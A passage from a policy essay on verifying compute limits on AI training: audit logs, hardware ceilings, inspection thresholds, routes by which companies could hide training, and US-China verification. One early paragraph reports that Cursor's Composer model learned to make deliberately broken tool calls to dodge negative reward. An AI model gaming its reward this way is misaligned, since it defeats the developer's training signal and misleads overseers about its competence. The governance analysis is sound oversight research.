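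A count that misses a generator can hide a violation. If the developer keeps one generated token in ten, the full total is 4.3 times the trainer's own FLOP, so a run of $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would look like a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which the draft treaty does not prohibit.

Missing a product that learns from its users does less immediate harm, since each update changes the model only slightly. But the model's behaviour can change in ways its developer didn't intend. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. A regulator who treated the product as ordinary inference would have no reason to ask about such changes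 between official releases.

### Reports, inspections and halts

How many mistakes a regulator can accept depends on what happens after a chip is flagged. A method from cybersecurity makes the comparison explicit. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets the point at which analysts should respond to a warning by comparing the cost of a false alarm, $C_{FP}$, with that of a missed attack, $C_{FN}$. If the probability of a real attack is $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_{FP}$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pC_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

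$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

In the paper's example, a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so analysts should act whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 9%.

The next table applies the formula to chips that might be feeding a training run. The costs are invented, and a missed generator costs 10 in every case.

| Consequence | Cost of a false count | Act when the probability exceeds |
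|---|---|---|
| The operator files a report | 1 | 9% |
| Inspectors visit | 10 | 50% |
| The operator must stop | 100 | 91% |

In the worked example, the probability that a counted unit feeds training is 30% under the all-passes criterion, 67% under the changing-weights criterion and 15% under the stored-text criterion. All three probabilities are high enough to justify asking for a report, but only the 67% is high enough to justify an inspection, and none is high enough to justify a halt.

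Even the changing-weights criterion is too narrow for deciding what operators must report. About 14% of the work it leaves out contributes to training, which is above the 9% needed to justify a report. Under these assumptions, the regulator would do best to require a report on all forward passes and let the operator explain which ones served customers.

These percentages would not carry over to a different operator. An independent laboratory that only tested other companies' new models would constantly load new weights, so the changing-weights criterion would wrongly flag all its work. A regulator would need some idea of what the operator does before sending inspectors.

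False alarms also limit inspections. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, although a single alarm is weak evidence of the true rate. Monitoring the whole facility produces far fewer false alarms. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test that combined successive five-minute readings gave a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 days without a large training run, but the test is designed to detect only the trainer.

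The Commission can already respond in stages. It can request information, evaluate a model, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A weak hardware signal could justify a request for information, and the answer might be enough to decide the next step. An operator could also use this process to delay a decision.

The case for acting on weaker evidence depends on the harm a missed run could do. If the harm from missing a generator were 1,000 instead of 10, the probability needed to justify a halt would fall from 91% to about 9%. Someone who thinks a hidden training run could lead to catastrophe might therefore accept stopping ten harmless services to stop one dangerous run, while someone who expects ordinary commercial harm would not. Better sensors would reduce mistakes but would not settle the disagreement over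 how much harm a missed run could do.

The distinction would matter less under some halts. One rule that Baker and colleagues consider would stop both further development and large-scale deployment of a model that posed unmanageable security risks. An inspector enforcing that rule would need to know which model the chips were running, but not whether its replies were going to customers or being used for training.

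## Can company records checked against hardware fill the gap?

Unlike chip measurements, company records can show which forward passes fed a training run. Hardware totals can limit how much work a company leaves out of those records. Together, the two could give a fair picture of how a large company divides its computing, but they would probably not rule out a single hidden training run. Closer checks would expose more of what a company or a country wants to keep secret.

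### Total chip activity as a ceiling

An inspector who can't tell training from inference can still work out the most training a set of chips could have done. The hardware-based estimate that Erben and colleagues describe multiplies the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. It counts every technique that ran on the chips, including rollouts, teacher models and discarded samples, but can't show which of them used the FLOP.

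The ceiling becomes useful once an inspector has confirmed what some of the chips were doing. The remainder is the most that a company could have hidden:

$$H_{\text{hidden}} \le H_{\text{total}} - H_{\text{verified}}$$

where each $H$ is a number of GPU-hours. This is the idea behind "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

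For a small operator, the ceiling may be enough without any registry. A chip capable of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second can do about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, so reaching the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold in a year would take nearly 800 of them. At the same utilisation, the hospital with 64 chips in the earlier example could reach about $8 \times 10^{23}$, whatever the chips were doing. That is below the $10^{24}$ at which the draft treaty prohibits training, but still in the range where it requires approval. An inspector who assumed peak speed instead of 40% would get $2 \times 10^{24}$ and could not rule out prohibited training.

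The ceiling is much higher for a company with many customers. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60% of their time to serve customers. An inspector confirms how many replies it sent, but can only estimate to within 10% how many GPU-hours they took. That uncertainty equals 6,000 chips running all year, or about 53 million GPU-hours, which is 19 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. The company could claim that its serving software was slow and use the difference to generate training data in secret. To check that claim, an inspector would need a way to estimate the best utilisation that a given workload could reach on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

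The inspector should also subtract GPU-hours, not FLOP. Decoding at 5% utilisation on 60% of the chips uses 7.5% of the FLOP that all the chips could do at 40% utilisation. Subtracting FLOP would leave 92.5% of the ceiling open, even though the chips spent most of the year serving customers.

Even a tight ceiling covers a company's chips rather than a particular model, and it excludes text generated on someone else's chips. Finding out which model the work went into requires records.

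### A log of what each job was for

Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log all the computing they use, publish a breakdown about every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. They call this verified compute allocation disclosure. Each log entry would give the type of chip, the time window and the GPU-hours, plus details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Other details in the log |
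|---|---|
| Research and development, including training | Owner, code, datasets, links to the jobs and agents it started and to the agent that started it |
| Customer inference | Account, model, tokens, transcript if the company may keep it, whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The same, plus a link to any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, transcript if the company may keep the input, a link to the work it monitors |

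A reinforcement learning run would appear under two headings. The trainer would count as research and development, and the generator as internal inference, where Dean and Larsen also put evaluations and internal coding agents. The generator's entry would record that its output feeds into training, which would distinguish it from an ordinary evaluation even if the two jobs drew the same power.

An auditor who knew the model's number of active weights could work out the FLOP used for inference from the log. But the training field records only yes or no, so the auditor would have to trace the dataset to learn which model the tokens trained. Companies would also have to correct old entries whenever they decided to train on stored output. Monitoring entries have no training field, so they would not show whether a company had reused a misuse classifier's scores as rewards.

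The published breakdown uses a broader category than work that feeds into training. Dean and Larsen divide computing into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't. The first group includes training, generating and filtering data, experiments on algorithms, and any internal inference that supports these. In the earlier example of a company with 100 units of chip time, this group could therefore account for as many as 55 units, compared with the 30 that fed into training.

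Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure uses invented percentages to show how customer traffic enters the total. Serving customers takes 19% of the company's computing, capabilities research takes 64%, and another 2% is customer inference that the company later trained on. Dean and Larsen add the last two and report 66% for capabilities. They include replies that the company paraphrased before training on them, which a search for matching text would miss. Under this method, sessions in a product like Cursor's Composer count if the company learns from them. Because the unit is GPU-hours, converted into a common chip type, rollouts also make up a much larger share of the total than they would in a count of FLOP.

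### What an error of 6% would leave open

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must establish both that the computing they can see matches the company's breakdown and that no other computing is hidden. The ceiling helps with hidden work only if the auditor knows about every chip, including rented ones.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. The 6% figure is a projection for a system that companies have not yet built. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan, which they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

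Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen want to cap capabilities work at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027. If the error is a share of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. That would weaken the cap but still be a large cut from 66%. For a company with 100,000 chips, though, 6% is 6,000 chips for a year. At 40% utilisation, they could do about $7.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than seven times the EU's threshold for a single model. An audit with that error could check roughly how a company divides its computing, but it could not rule out an undeclared run.

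Dean and Larsen list seven ways to attack the system. They worry most that a company will have the work done on another company's chips or describe capabilities work as something else, because it could drift into either without telling an explicit lie. They recommend that companies state in each report that they are doing neither.

To expose mislabelled work, the company would describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities side in each report, drawn at random in proportion to their computing. If mislabelled projects used 10% of that side's computing, 30 draws would miss all of them only 4% of the time. If they used 2%, the draws would miss them all 55% of the time. Even when a mislabelled project was drawn, someone would have to recognise it from its description, and the description of a dataset generated "for safety testing" could be the same whether or not the company later trained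 a better coding model on it.

Outside chips are a harder problem for synthetic data and rollouts, since text is easy to send. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of an outside firm that generates synthetic data or runs the rollouts, then sends back the filtered or graded results. On the developer's books, this could look like serving a customer. The paper suggests that companies promise not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customers' data or anything else they keep from serving customers. An auditor could check those promises in contracts and training sets, but a training set full of web pages would be harder to check because chatbots wrote many of them.

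Lifland, Dean and Larsen all published these proposals through the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### Re-running samples and questioning staff

An auditor who doesn't trust a log can check it against other evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch violations alone. The table applies these layers to a generator.

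| Layer | What it might show about generated text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code and model ran | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers |
| Taps on network links | Whether traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, with re-runs of declared work | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Needs a separate cluster that both sides trust |
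| Whistleblowers | What the text was for | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | What the text was for, and whether accounts agree | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Undeclared chips and secret buyers | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The technical layers cover less than the log does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a method for proving that a cluster ran no undeclared work, but deliberately does not address whether the declared work complied with the rules. Re-running a sample of a generator's output has the same limit, because it does not check the company's account of what it did with the text.

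An auditor could test that account by taking entries marked as not feeding into training and searching for their text in the company's training data. A match would expose a false entry, but finding none would prove little, because the company might have rewritten the text, sold it or not yet used it. To fully confirm that an entry did not feed into training, the auditor would need the training data for every model the company made afterwards.

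Employees know things that company records may not contain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes interviews and whistleblower programs as likely to be effective, and Baker and colleagues consider them among the verification layers most ready for use because they need no new technology. They work better when more people know the secret. If each person independently had a 5% chance of reporting a hidden run, the chance of at least one report would be 64% with 20 people and 23% with five. A secret pre-training run would involve many engineers, but misdescribing the purpose of a generator's output might involve only a few, since the people who run inference chips needn't know where the text goes.

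Companies have begun to allow some of this access. In November 2026 the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster.

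OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they may see model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, and may talk to the researchers responsible. An auditor tracing generated text would need much the same access, though these assessors are studying alignment and safeguards, not compute. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Under these terms, an employee's remark that a dataset went into training would help an auditor know where to look, but the auditor could not publish it on that basis alone.

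Inference is also hard to monitor completely, because a verifier must know about every copy of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on large pre-training runs but acknowledges that agreements may later have to focus on inference or post-training instead. One approach it considers promising is to keep the weights inside a secure data centre and monitor that data centre closely. This would cover synthetic data that a company generates with its own model, but not a developer that trains a student model on replies bought from a teacher model abroad.

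### Limits that ask less about purpose

Some rules apply regardless of what each forward pass was for, and the simplest of these limits the number of chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that the US Commerce Department's November rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100s. The limit is the same whether the chips generate data or train models, so nobody can get around it by calling training inference.

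A chip limit still allows a lot of training. In a year, 760 such chips at 40% utilisation could do just under $10^{25}$ FLOP, and they could supply the GPU-hours used for all of V3's training in about five months. If the limit applies to each data centre separately, a company could also rent fewer chips than the limit at each of several data centres. The limit also reduces ordinary services as much as training.

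A cap on a company's total computing has the same weakness, and most of the cut could fall on customers. Suppose a regulator allowed the company in the earlier example only 50 of its 100 units. If the company protected the 30 that feed training, it would have 20 left for the customers, safeguards, evaluations and internal agents that used to take 70. The cap would halve the company's computing without slowing its training. To prevent this, a regulator has to limit research separately, as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends with a hard cap on total R&D compute. The essay describes significant downsides to relying on taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training. A cap on R&D would again require classifying work, but only into research and everything else.

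The AI Futures Project proposes the reverse rule, a minimum share of computing for outside customers, for example 70%. An auditor would check who receives the tokens, which is easier to establish than whether anyone will train on them. At 100%, the rule would amount to a pause. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company could generate training data before the rule took effect and use it afterwards. Stockpiling would work for synthetic data and text distillation, but would help much less with GRPO, which needs answers generated with nearly current weights.

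Another rule limits which models may help with AI research. Under a nine-month lag, for instance, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months ago. The forum users elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on R&D computing similar to or slightly better than such a lag, and would combine the two if politics allowed. The lag is hard to apply to rollouts because the model that generates them is the one in training, often only minutes old. A strict reading would therefore prohibit reinforcement learning altogether. A looser reading would have to exempt rollouts and distinguish them from research that a new model does for its developers.

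The chips themselves could also limit training. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years on training new frontier models, during which factories would make only chips suited to running existing models. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Such chips could still generate rollouts, so a developer with a setup like Beam's would need fewer than a fifth as many training-capable chips for reinforcement learning.

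Holliday adds that the chips could be set up to run only approved models. Every weight refresh during on-policy reinforcement learning creates a new, unapproved version of the model, so training would stop unless the developer generated rollouts on other chips. An approved model could still write synthetic data or act as a teacher for distillation.

### What ordinary users would lose

People could keep using today's chatbots if companies stopped building more powerful ones (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, 2026). Service might even improve. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, companies shift chips away from research, which raises the share of computing that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

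Users would also get new models later, and a ban on training with customers' data would end the quick updates that Cursor makes from its users' sessions. The ban might please people who dislike having their conversations used for training, but it would remove corrections that users had helped to make.

A rushed international agreement would be the most disruptive. The AI Futures Project warns that if two countries agreed to stop training without preparing any verification, each might have to shut down the large majority of its GPUs. A monitor can check that a chip is off without learning anything about its work, but the shutdown would stop chatbots as well as training runs.

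### What a rival would have to reveal

In 2026 War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, published an analysis of a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Its central argument is that each additional check may reveal something valuable, and that hiding the valuable part leaves doubt. The analysis draws on negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but on-site inspections gave opportunities for spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

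The table compares what the options above would demand from a rival.

| Option | What the rival reveals | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down most chips | Where the chips are, and how many | Whether it has others |
| Cap on the number of chips | The same, and how much computing it can mobilise | What the permitted chips do |
| Regular published shares of computing | Its priorities, and when they change | Mislabelled and outsourced work |
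| Sealed re-runs of samples | Ideally only whether the sample passed | Rewritten text, abandoned attempts, unmonitored chips |
| Auditors among the staff | Potentially anything the staff know | Whether staff lie, and whom the auditors tell |

Even a series of totals may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, according to War on the Rocks, and records of when chips were available may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it has better tools to analyse them. Dean and Larsen's fortnightly reports would provide 26 such totals a year for each company.

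To count rollouts, a verifier would need to know more than it does for pre-training, including how many attempts the developer generated, how many it discarded, and which other models processed the answers. A rival who saw this information would learn much of the training method.

To limit what a verifier learns, Cankaya proposes a sealed environment that would analyse the evidence and release only a statement in a format both sides had agreed in advance. This works while the answer is "compliant", but after a failed check the verifier will want to see more, and the cause might be a technical fault. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which discusses the same design, recommends testing for typical false alarms and agreeing beforehand on steps for further disclosure, ending with a decision on whether the problem was error or malice. For a generator, the last step might be to show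 a rival the training data.

China and the United States are far from agreeing on such terms. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, discuss approaches based on oversight, cryptographic or other proof, and infrastructure. They write that these mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries accept will take more research and testing.

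A government could avoid the problem by limiting only its own companies, since its regulator can demand records that a foreign rival would never hand over, but it would lose part of its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. It concludes that restricting American companies' computing or their use of AI in research would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely.

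If the two countries did negotiate, they might repeat the compromise of 1963 and cover only what they could check without much intrusion. Large pre-training runs would be the obvious choice, because a power meter might detect their synchronised weight updates. Rollouts and synthetic data would then fall outside the agreement, as underground tests did, and developers would have a reason to move more of their work to these activities.
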